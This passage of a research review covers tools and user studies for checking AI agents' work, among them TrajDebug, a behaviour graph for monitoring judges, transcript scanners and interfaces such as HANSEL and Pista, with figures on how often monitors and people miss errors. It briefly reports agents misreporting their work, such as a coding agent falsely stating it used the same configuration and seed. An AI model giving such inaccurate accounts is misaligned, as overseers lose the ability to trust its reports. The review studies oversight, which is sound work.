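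The test also doesn't measure whether a summary contradicts itself. Krishna and colleagues studied faithfulness to the source, not coherence, and when they planted an error, they even edited the surrounding text to keep the summary consistent. Comparing each unit with the source is like comparing each step with the task instructions, and it leaves out comparisons between units.

Raters can save work by checking a random half of the units. The resulting scores ranked summaries much as the full scores did (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), though the spread between raters rose by 30 to 40 percent. This works for estimating how common errors are, but a random half of a run would include both parts of a relational flaw only about a quarter of the time, as the table above shows.

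Limited input length, one of the original reasons for splitting, has since become less of a constraint. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, while in 2026 Sun and colleagues gave models complete agent sessions of up to 326,612 tokens. But a model that can take in a long input may not use it well. When three models read the raw sessions, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67 percent of the shortest third of sessions and 42 percent of the longest third, though the long sessions may also have been harder in other ways. Newer methods still use shortened histories and narrow questions, now mainly to help a model find what matters in material it could read whole.

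### The TrajDebug method

TrajDebug is the method that Qi and colleagues developed to find the critical error in a failed run. An AI model does most of the work, in five stages:

1. It writes three versions of every step, with limits of 3,000, 1,200 and 600 characters. Its prompt asks it to keep constraints and plans in all three and to copy names, numbers and error messages exactly.
2. It checks each step alongside the task instructions and the earlier steps, with the most distant steps in their shortest version. To flag an error, it must quote both the wrong words and the words they conflict with, which may come from the instructions, an earlier step or the same step. A flag without both quotes doesn't count.
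3. It groups flags that conflict with the same thing, such as one booking rule, into a single error.
4. It works out whether the agent later corrected each error and whether the error affected the end of the run. A corrected error stays on the list only if the correction came so late that more than half the run had gone by in between. An uncorrected error stays only if it caused an irreversible change or shows up in later steps or the outcome.
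5. It chooses the remaining error whose first step best explains the failure. It can choose a step outside the list, but only with evidence for doing so.

In the airline run described earlier, the model flagged 15 conflicts and grouped them into nine errors. Four remained after the fourth stage, and the model chose the one that began at step 25.

This design keeps some context from distant steps. When the model checks step 110 of the renewal analysis, it also sees a short version of step 14, and it can catch the flaw if that version still mentions the dropped records. It may miss gradual drift, though. Under its prompt, the model should not flag drift across many steps unless one step explicitly departs from the goal. An agent that narrows its definition of "customer" a little at a time might never take such a step.

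Qi and colleagues tested TrajDebug on 869 failed runs from seven sets. The table shows how often each method found the exact step, averaged over the sets.

| Method | Base model | Exact step found | Tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrajDebug | Qwen3-235B | 34.1% | 1,382,000 |
| One direct prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3% | Not reported |
| Majority vote of 40 direct prompts | Qwen3-235B | 29.6% | 1,404,000 |
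| One direct prompt | Qwen3-235B | 25.7% | 35,000 |
| AgentDebugger | Qwen3-235B | 23.7% | 1,398,000 |
| AgentRx | Qwen3-235B | 23.1% | 219,000 |
| CHIEF | Qwen3-235B | 18.8% | 308,000 |

TrajDebug's lead over the best direct prompt is small, but that prompt used a different model. With the same model, TrajDebug beats one direct prompt by 8.4 points, and beats 40 prompts that together used slightly more tokens than TrajDebug by about 4.5 points. The other three systems also divide the work into parts. AgentDebugger uses a list of error types, AgentRx looks for broken constraints, and CHIEF builds a graph of causes. All three did worse than a single direct prompt to the model they run on, so splitting the task does not always improve results.

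The direct prompts also used runs truncated to 2,048 characters per step and 16,384 tokens per run. Allowing more characters per step didn't raise accuracy, but the researchers report no test with a higher limit for the whole run. Gemini might have matched or beaten TrajDebug if given the long runs in full.

The amount of history included in each check affected accuracy the most. TrajDebug's average accuracy on TrajErrBench was 38.6 percent. When the researchers replaced the three versions of each step with simple truncation, accuracy fell to 17.6 percent, below the 30.1 percent for a direct prompt to the same model. Checking steps one by one with a truncated history was therefore worse than not splitting the run at all. Accuracy was 33.6 percent without the rule about quotes and 31.3 percent without the stage that sorts errors by their effects.

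The gains also varied by type of run. On the coding runs, TrajDebug found 21 of 86 critical steps, compared with 15 for a direct prompt to the same model. On the 400 customer-service runs, it found only one more critical step than Gemini did.

The list of errors left after the fourth stage contained the labelled step in 42.0 percent of runs, compared with 14.2 percent for random lists of the same size. A human reviewer who checked only the listed steps would have missed the labelled one in the other 58 percent of runs.

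Qi and colleagues also used the diagnoses to help an agent retry the same tasks. The agent succeeded 2 to 3 percentage points more often when given the step TrajDebug identified than when given the step from a direct prompt, with the rest of the advice unchanged. This is a modest gain for a method that uses 40 times as many tokens.

### The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph

Rearranging the record can also bring distant steps together. The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which Sun and colleagues introduced in October 2026, does this with ordinary software rather than an AI model.

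The software gives each paragraph and tool call in an agent's session an identifier and keeps its original text. It then groups them by activity under three headings: what the user asked for, what the agent did and how the agent responded. It groups these activities by task and links tasks that follow or refer to each other. An AI judge receives the rearranged record as a single input.

In the renewal analysis, this could bring the question, the dropped records and the 75 percent claim closer together. But the software relies on explicit links, such as reply and tool-call identifiers, rather than on what the steps mean. If the whole run served a single request, all 120 steps might end up in one group, and the judge would still have to find the two that conflict.

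For code, the software groups each result with the conditions and operations that produce it, and links functions that call or pass data to each other. Here the judge sees only part of the material. The judge chooses files from a list ranked by relevance to the task document, and the software adds functions directly linked to the relevant ones.

AgentMonBench, the accompanying benchmark, has three parts with 100 examples each. For SpecGAP, the researchers deleted 484 requirements from projects' documents but left the code that implements them. The judge must find the behaviour the documents no longer cover, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions. SilentSwap contains the 500 planted code changes described earlier, five per project. FeedbackTrace, the only part that tests judges on agent trajectories, contains the real sessions, each cut off before the user's complaint.

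Sun and colleagues use nine measures, all from 0 to 1. Three of them show most directly whether a judge found the decision or behaviour in question:

- Semantic F1, for deleted requirements, combines the share of the judge's findings that are right with the share of deleted requirements that it found. A partial match counts as half.
- Change correctness, for planted changes, is 1 if the judge correctly describes all five changes in a project, 0.5 if it describes four, and 0 otherwise.
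- Verification point alignment, for real sessions, is 1 if the judge names the decision the user should have confirmed, its effect and the choice to be made. A partial match scores 0.5.

Three other metrics use fixed rules to measure whether the judge located the evidence. Localization F1 compares the code the judge cites for each deleted requirement with the labelled code. The localization score measures how much the cited lines overlap with each planted change. The evidence hit rate is the share of sessions in which the judge cites at least one labelled unit.

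The table averages each measure over the eight models in the study, first with the raw material and then with the graph.

| Measure | Raw material | Graph | Models that improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding: semantic F1 | 0.348 | 0.404 | 7 of 8 |
| Finding: change correctness | 0.413 | 0.439 | 7 of 8 |
| Finding: verification point alignment | 0.421 | 0.469 | 7 of 8 |
| Locating: localization F1 | 0.389 | 0.484 | 8 of 8 |
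| Locating: localization score | 0.405 | 0.558 | 8 of 8 |
| Locating: evidence hit rate | 0.505 | 0.564 | 8 of 8 |

The graph raised the finding measures by 0.03 to 0.06 and the locating measures by 0.06 to 0.15. On the real sessions, the gains were similar, at about 0.05 for finding and 0.06 for locating. The much larger gains in locating evidence came from the two parts that use code.

Some models did not improve on some measures. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash became slightly worse at finding deleted requirements (0.376 to 0.372) and at asking useful questions about them (0.832 to 0.807). GPT-5.6 Sol's change correctness stayed at 0.598. In the real sessions, GPT-5.6 Terra's verification point alignment fell from 0.513 to 0.508. Its evidence support score, which rates all the cited evidence together, fell from 0.588 to 0.565, even though the model cited at least one labelled unit more often.

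These small changes could easily be noise. Two AI models scored six of the nine measures, including the three finding measures, and the two scorers disagreed in 8 of 48 comparisons about whether a model had improved. The locating measures in the table don't have this problem.

Sun and colleagues tested three models with parts of the method removed. The localization score fell most, by 0.15 to 0.21, when the software no longer used the task document to rank files and match passages to code. It fell by 0.11 to 0.14 without the grouping by function and the links between functions.

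### False alarms and misread evidence

All the examples in the main test contain something to report, so Sun and colleagues ran a separate test in which half had nothing to report. In all three parts of the benchmark, three models caught more of the cases that deserved a report when they had the graph. The false alarm rate fell in eight of the nine comparisons, but rose from 52 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna on planted changes.

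On the real sessions, the graph raised GLM-5.3's hit rate from 46 to 54 percent and cut its false-alarm rate from 36 to 16 percent. Most of its flags would still be wrong if few sessions deserved a report. Among 1,000 sessions of which 50 deserved one, the model would raise 27 correct flags and 152 false ones with the graph, compared with 23 and 342 without it. Even with the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 84 percent of the sessions with nothing to report, so its hit rate of 94 percent is weak evidence that it can identify the sessions that deserve a report.

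The researchers also examined why the three models failed despite the graph. Each model failed on 55 to 66 of the 100 real sessions, depending on which AI judge scored them, and in all of these failures the model had received the labelled evidence. On the code tasks, the model had received the evidence in roughly 70 to 80 percent of failures. In tests of video judges, most remaining errors also occurred even though the sampled frames contained enough evidence. Better splitting and sorting can bring the two halves of a flaw together, but the judge still has to recognise that they conflict.

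Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review tool for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five tasks based on real problems. In one, the agent compared a new search method with a saved baseline on 24 problems. After a software failure, it switched to a fallback that used one stream of random numbers for all the problems, while the baseline had used a separate stream for each. Without the tool, the agent reported that it had used the same configuration and seed, but with the tool it noticed the mismatch, told the user and reran the test. The agent did each task only once with the tool and once without, so these cases show what such a review can catch but not how often it would.

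### Choosing segments of a video

A video judge that receives only some of the frames is similarly limited, because it can compare only the moments those frames show. In *Artifact-Aware Evaluation for High-Quality Video Generation*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split the evaluation into separate yes-or-no questions, one for each of ten kinds of defect, instead of asking for one overall score. They also choose short segments with a lot of motion, where they expect more defects, rather than spacing the frames evenly.

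To select frames, the software first estimates optical flow, which is how far each part of the picture moves between one frame and the next. It uses this to give every frame a motion score, smooths the scores, and takes about three frames around each of the three highest peaks. If this yields fewer than ten frames, it adds frames from the gaps between them to reach ten.

In January 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported tests on AI-generated clips in which people had marked each kind of defect as present or absent. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on such labels, once for each of three ways of choosing ten frames. It answered 84.4 percent of questions correctly with frames from the motion-heavy segments, 80.0 percent with evenly spaced frames and 71.4 percent with random ones. Compared with even spacing, the motion-heavy segments raised accuracy by about 5 points for motion and camera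 defects and about 3 points for defects of appearance. The researchers report only accuracy, so it is unclear whether the model caught more defects or raised fewer false alarms.

They also didn't test which defects the selection misses, but the procedure suggests some. A five-second clip at 24 frames per second has 120 frames, so ten evenly spaced frames that include the first and last are about 13 frames apart. If one of two footballs is missing for a full second, at least one of those ten frames must show a single ball. The motion-based method puts nine of its ten frames into three groups, each spanning less than a tenth of a second. If the ball vanishes while the players stand still and the camera moves quickly at other times, the judge may never see a frame without it.

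Gradual drift is even easier to miss. A face that slowly becomes another face creates no peak in motion, and frames within one group are too close together to show the change. The judge could notice it only by comparing groups, which may all come from the same part of the clip. An object that should move but stays still creates no peak either. A hand with six fingers throughout the clip is easier to catch, since almost any selection of frames showing the hand will include the flaw.

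The method is better suited to catching a brief smear or a sudden jump during fast movement, which evenly spaced frames can miss. A mixed selection might catch more of both kinds of flaw. For example, two of the ten frames could come from the beginning and end of the clip, so that the judge can compare the first face with the last, and the other eight could come from the moments with the most motion.

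## Review software and interfaces tested with users

Even when software splits up a trajectory well, someone still has to review the result. Researchers who evaluate agents use some tools to search and label large collections of transcripts, their usual term for logs of agent runs. Other tools are meant to help the person who requested the work decide whether to trust it. Several studies have tested this second kind of tool with small groups of users.

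### From a log to a finding

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that the UK AI Security Institute developed with Meridian Labs. The tool takes the log of a finished run and places each of the main agent's outputs on a timeline. Programs called scanners then go through the log. Structural scanners copy facts already in the log, such as token counts and messages from a human operator. Judged scanners have a language model label what the agent was doing, using categories the evaluator defined beforehand. Transect stores the results in tables and draws a report in which every label links to its source, much as the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph keeps the original text of each unit.

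Transect is built on Inspect Scout, a more general package that represents transcripts, runs scanners and stores their results. Docent, another widely used tool, uses language models to help users explore transcripts interactively.

Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on a run in which an agent wrote a machine-learning paper, producing 13 million tokens and launching 79 sub-agents. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and only two ended up labelled as forming hypotheses. A reader of the report can see this at a glance, whereas reading the log would take weeks. But the model gave each output a single main label, so it could have missed hypotheses that the agent formed while doing something else. The researchers therefore call a missing label weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

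*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) is for people who label the steps of an agent's run themselves. It reads six log formats and turns each run into a nested list, in which a delegated task contains the steps of the agent that carried it out. A model reads ten sampled runs and suggests questions, such as "Was this step correct?" The user edits the questions, and then the model and the user both answer them.

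One of their examples contains a relational flaw that checking the final answer would miss. A coordinating agent asked another agent whether Bill McCutcheon was an actor. The second agent reasoned that he was a software engineer but then answered "yes", and the final answer happened to be right.

### What automated scans miss

There is very little evidence on how many real problems these scans miss. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, used Docent to look for problems such as agents breaking instructions. People checked at least 30 of the flagged runs on each of three benchmarks and confirmed 87, 94 and 100 percent of the flags. They did not estimate how many problems the scan missed, because finding missed problems in long transcripts is much harder than checking flagged ones.

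A scan with high precision like this can have almost any miss rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs contain a problem. A scan that flags 50 runs, 45 of them correctly, has a precision of 90 percent but misses 55 of the 100. A scan that flags ten runs, nine of them correctly, has the same precision but misses 91.

To estimate how many problems a scan misses, people also have to grade runs that it didn't flag. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) did this with a random sample of transcripts, weighted to represent the whole set. The scanners were generally more likely to flag transcripts that people had graded as having serious problems. But one scanner, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for tool failures, could barely distinguish transcripts with failures from the others. Scanning twice and accepting a flag from either scan catches more problems but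 also produces more false alarms.

The other evidence is about consistency. In the Transect example, all five labels agreed for about 82 percent of outputs. Two models using Annotrace agreed on 91 percent of answers (kappa 0.82), but there were only 22, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 72 to 97 percent. Pilditch and colleagues stress that such agreement does not make the labels correct.

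### The aquarium task

The most detailed evidence on how people use traces comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a February 2026 paper by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lets the user edit its plan, approve its actions or take over.

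In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to find out how much a family of four that visits the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer.

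The estimated price is a relational flaw because the final figure looks like any other unless the reader connects it to the failed search. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this assumption. The agent prompted one, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

The other tasks went better. One of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart ended with the wrong result, as did five of ten attempts to collect recipes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which showed that the agent had added three items, but the cart contained only two. These counts measure the combined performance of the person and the agent, so they don't show how often the person missed an error.

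Nine of the 12 participants found the trace too wordy, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts. Eight wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, and would then have to catch up by reading the trace.

### Three ways to summarise a trace

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries:

- The Flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
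- The Citation design explained the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots.
- The Specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum membership did not need to cover guests.

The researchers made the summaries by hand from real runs. Participants saw each finished task with its summary and could also open the full trace. They then said whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

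| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The Specification did best, but each design had its own three tasks, so its errors may have been easier to find. People also spent more than two minutes longer on it and opened the full trace more often than with the other designs. Some complained that it separated the answer from its context.

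When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Judging the process this way mostly tests the plan, not whether the agent carried it out correctly. For example, opening the right website, filtering the results and picking the cheapest is a sensible plan, but the Flowchart shows the same boxes whether the agent filtered for the right city or the wrong one.

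A process that looks reasonable is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose half of all answers are right, and the process looks reasonable in 90 percent of runs with right answers and 80 percent of runs with wrong ones. A reviewer who sees a reasonable-looking process should then raise their confidence in the answer only from 50 to 53 percent (0.9/1.7).

Testing an agent's work can reassure people in the same way. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the silent defect. Some produced relevant evidence but misread it.

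### A faster interface with the same misses

The third study tested a new interface that combined the Specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and highlighted the evidence in the screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original one. Half of the answers were wrong.

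Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations. This allows comparisons between measures with different units, such as seconds and confidence ratings. For two separate groups of observations,

g = (new average − old average) / pooled standard deviation × [1 − 3/(4 × df − 1)]

The pooled standard deviation combines the spread of the two groups, and df is the total number of observations minus two. The last factor corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate the difference. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

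People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new interface and 270.8 with the old one. The pooled standard deviation was 61.7 seconds, and there were 26 such judgments:

g = (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 × (1 − 3/95) = −0.65

If the times were normally distributed, a random time with the new interface would have about a 68 percent chance of being shorter than a random time with the old one. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are also compatible with no gain in speed. Across all judgments, including those on correct answers, people were only 12 seconds faster on average, with a g of −0.29.

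Accuracy barely changed, rising from 73 percent with the old interface to 77 percent with the new one (g = 0.18). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the whole gain came from accepting two more correct answers with the new one.

When people accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence higher with the new interface (4.82 out of 7) than with the old one (3.64), a difference of g = 0.85. The size of this effect is very uncertain because the confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88 and was calculated as if the 22 misses were independent, even though some came from the same person.

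With the old interface, people who accepted an answer were more confident on average when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64). With the new one, they were about as confident when it was right (4.71) as when it was wrong (4.82). If the effect is real, reviewers' doubts no longer help identify wrongly accepted answers with the new interface. A company that asked for a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure would have caught more of the missed errors with the old one.

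As the researchers suggest, the green check marks may have contributed to the problem. The researchers prepared the checklist from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting got a check mark. A separate judge might avoid some of these errors but would make others.

### HANSEL, Atlas and AgentGUI

HANSEL shows users the web pages behind a web agent's answer instead of describing them. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first analysed 96 agent runs and found that only a quarter of the steps were needed to check the answer. The rest were page loads, failed attempts and abandoned searches. HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the pages that matter, reopens them with the agent's filters and searches in place, and highlights the evidence. In one run, the agent looked for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit. With HANSEL,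 a user can see the wrong city on the page and correct it there.

Fourteen people each checked four answers with HANSEL and four with a standard interface that listed the agent's sources. Both interfaces also included the step-by-step trajectory. Participants had to submit the right answer, not just notice errors. When they succeeded, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it, and they found the work easier with HANSEL. When the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Average confidence rose much more than accuracy, from 4.82 out of 7 without HANSEL to 6.05 with it.

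*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is for longer runs, in which an agent might read a hundred papers and carry out dozens of experiments overnight. It displays the run as a tree that shows what the agent pursued, postponed and ruled out. Fourteen researchers reviewed one run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat window and file viewer. Their median rating for how well they understood the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it, and 13 of the 14 reported a lower workload with Atlas. The ordinary log also contained the postponed and ruled-out options, but the researchers had trouble finding them.

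The study did not count the errors that participants found or missed. Some participants said both interfaces were equally useful for judging whether findings contradicted each other, the judgment that matters most for relational flaws. The tree might also leave out an important choice that the agent did not treat as a choice. If the agent treated dropping incomplete records as routine, step 14 might not get a branch.

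*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly people could look up facts about an agent's run, such as how long the agent spent on each part or which files it produced. Eight participants averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with an existing dashboard. They answered 93 percent of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80 percent with the dashboard, though one score of 50 percent pulled down the dashboard's average. The questions came with directions to the right part of the interface, so the study measured how well people could read the display and did not test whether they would know what to look for.

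The table below includes Pista, a spreadsheet agent that lets people review each step before the next one begins (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*). "Linked Specification" is the final interface from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

| Interface | People | Errors found or corrected | Other results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linked Specification | 12 | 13 of 24 wrong answers caught, the same as without it | Faster when catching errors, more confident after misses |
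| HANSEL | 14 | 19 of 28 wrong answers corrected, compared with 17 | Faster, less effort, more confident |
| Pista | 16 | 2.12 issues found per session, compared with 1.75 | Task success of 0.53, compared with 0.50 |
| Atlas | 14 | Not counted | Better ratings for understanding, lower reported workload |
| AgentGUI | 8 | Not tested | Faster and more accurate at looking up facts |

### What the small samples could have missed

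Small samples can reveal large and consistent effects. Every participant preferred Atlas for understanding the agent's decisions, and a larger study would be unlikely to reverse that. In the AgentGUI study, the p-value for questions about how the agent had spent its time was 0.008, the lowest the researchers' test can produce with eight people, so all eight must have been faster on those questions.

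The studies provide much less evidence about how well people catch errors, because each person judged only a few wrong answers. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people caught 54 percent of the wrong answers with each interface. If the judgments were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would extend about 28 percentage points in either direction, so the study could have missed a large improvement or a large decline. For HANSEL's wrong answers, the interval runs from about 18 points worse to 32 points better.

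Researchers would need about 140 judgments of wrong answers per interface to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 54 to 70 percent. With two per person, as in that study, this would take 70 people. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recruited 48 people, more than any of the studies in the table, but it compared four strategies. If each person used only one, there would be 12 people per strategy, and the study would be likely to detect only very large differences.

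The Linked Specification and HANSEL studies have limits that more participants would not fix. Half of the answers in these studies were wrong, and participants were there to check them. In everyday use, errors are often rarer, which makes people more likely to miss them. HANSEL's participants also had a researcher present throughout. Each study lasted only one session, so a growing habit of trusting the highlighted evidence would not have appeared.

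### Full traces and summaries

People seem to know that full traces are useful and still dislike reading them. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants on average ranked the original interface behind all three summaries for overall preference (3.00 out of 4), but ahead of them for checking an answer (2.00).

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 42.1 percent of survey respondents said they sometimes read less of an agent's reasoning, or none of it, because they are short of time, tired or given too much information. In interviews, practitioners also said they supervised an agent less closely as they grew more confident in it.

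Even a simple task can produce a long record. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a team of five agents that answered a question about which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words per minute.

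A summary saves most of that time by omitting details, and it can easily omit errors of execution. Passi and Singh point out that researchers may write in a scientific paper that they "cleaned the data", a phrase that can hide important decisions about which measurements to keep. The same phrase would accurately summarize step 14 in the renewal analysis.

One solution is to let people move from the summary to the details, as HANSEL and the Linked Specification do. Both seem to save time, but the summary still influences which details people open. HANSEL's model found 86 percent of the pages that human annotators considered necessary, so it left out about one in seven. It also looks for pages that led to the agent's answer and discards abandoned plans. If the agent gave up on the official price list and used an old blog post, HANSEL might show only the blog post.

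Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for some of this missing information: what the agent had failed to find, which sources it had not tried and what other options it had. This is why the list of assumptions was popular. Such a list also helps with relational flaws, because it can put a decision from step 14 next to the answer it affects. But someone or something still has to recognise that the decision was an assumption.

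### Reviewing during the run

Sabouri and colleagues argue that review at the end comes too late. By then, the user can tell little about the agent's individual decisions from the combined result and has to reconstruct the reasoning. Pista therefore stops whenever the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It explains the step in plain language, shows the formula and highlights the cells involved. The user can ask questions or correct the step before the agent continues. If a correction affects later steps, Pista creates a new branch and keeps the old one for comparison.

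In the renewal analysis, Pista would probably stop at step 14, because dropping records changes the data. The user would then see the decision while it was still easy to reverse. But the agent would not yet have made the claim about all customers, so the user would have to think ahead to how it might use the remaining records to see the problem. At the end of the run, the user could review both the decision and the claim, but would have to find the decision among the earlier steps.

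The 16 people who tested Pista reported feeling like co-owners of the result, and some caught errors that Sabouri and colleagues believe a later review would have missed. The quantitative evidence for a benefit is only modest, because the difference between 2.12 and 1.75 issues per session amounts to six more over 16 sessions, and task success was nearly the same. Pista was also compared with a baseline agent rather than a tool designed for later review, such as HANSEL, so the study doesn't show that reviewing during the run is better than reviewing well afterwards.

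By contrast, Zhang, Hwang and Nam argue that people delegate tedious work because they don't want to spend their attention on it, so an agent that keeps stopping for approval takes away much of the benefit. People who are asked often may also start approving automatically. Where the agent stops also matters. In an early test of Pista with eight people, participants found very small steps wordy and disruptive, and large ones hard to check.

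The stakes should influence whether someone reviews an agent's work during the run or afterward. Someone can correct a wrong aquarium price after the run, but a later review can't undo a payment or recall an email. Task length also matters. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, based on interviews with 17 developers, notes that they mostly delegated small tasks, which made watching the agent optional and checking its work later easier. It warns that this may not hold for longer and more complex work.

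*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a compromise called batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. This interrupts the reviewer less often than step-by-step approval and puts related actions side by side. But a boundary between batches can separate the two halves of a relational flaw, just as a boundary between windows can.

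### Better displays and the burden on users

Passi and Singh doubt that any of these arrangements will work if the user remains the main safeguard. In their view, users can step in effectively only if they know the agent's limits, can see clearly what it is doing and have real control over it. Products often provide a pause button or an approval prompt without meeting these conditions. A user who can't tell when to pause the agent is then held responsible for failures that its makers or the user's employer could have prevented.

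The evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the result fell within the accepted range and would have passed a check of the output alone. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had worked.

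In another case, an agent had to label when a fly's legs were on the ground and when they were moving. The lead researcher first plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate as the fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong before the labelling begins. The plot saves a lot of reading. But if the agent passes data between two programming languages, one counting from zero and the other from one, it can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look plausible.

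These cases come from experts who had time to investigate. They show that such failures happen, but not how often ordinary users would miss them.

The tool builders' strongest argument is that the same information can be much easier to use in a different form, as the Atlas study found. Faster checking could also help reviewers find more errors in a working day, even with the same catch rate per answer. At HANSEL's average times, a reviewer could check about 29 percent more answers per hour. People who now skip checking might start if it took less effort. None of the studies tested this, and the rise in confidence could instead lead people to check less.

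Passi and Singh also recommend better displays, such as ones that let users click part of an output to see the steps and reasoning behind it. The Linked Specification is similar, and people caught no more wrong answers with it than without it. One study of 12 people isn't enough to show whether the idea works, but it gives some support to their broader point that a display alone may not be enough.

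Organisations that deploy agents should therefore give reviewers time, training and access to records, decide in advance what counts as an incident, and specify who can stop an agent or reject its output. For the renewal analysis, this would mean giving an employee enough time to find out what happened to the missing customers and the authority to hold back the 75 percent figure until they had.
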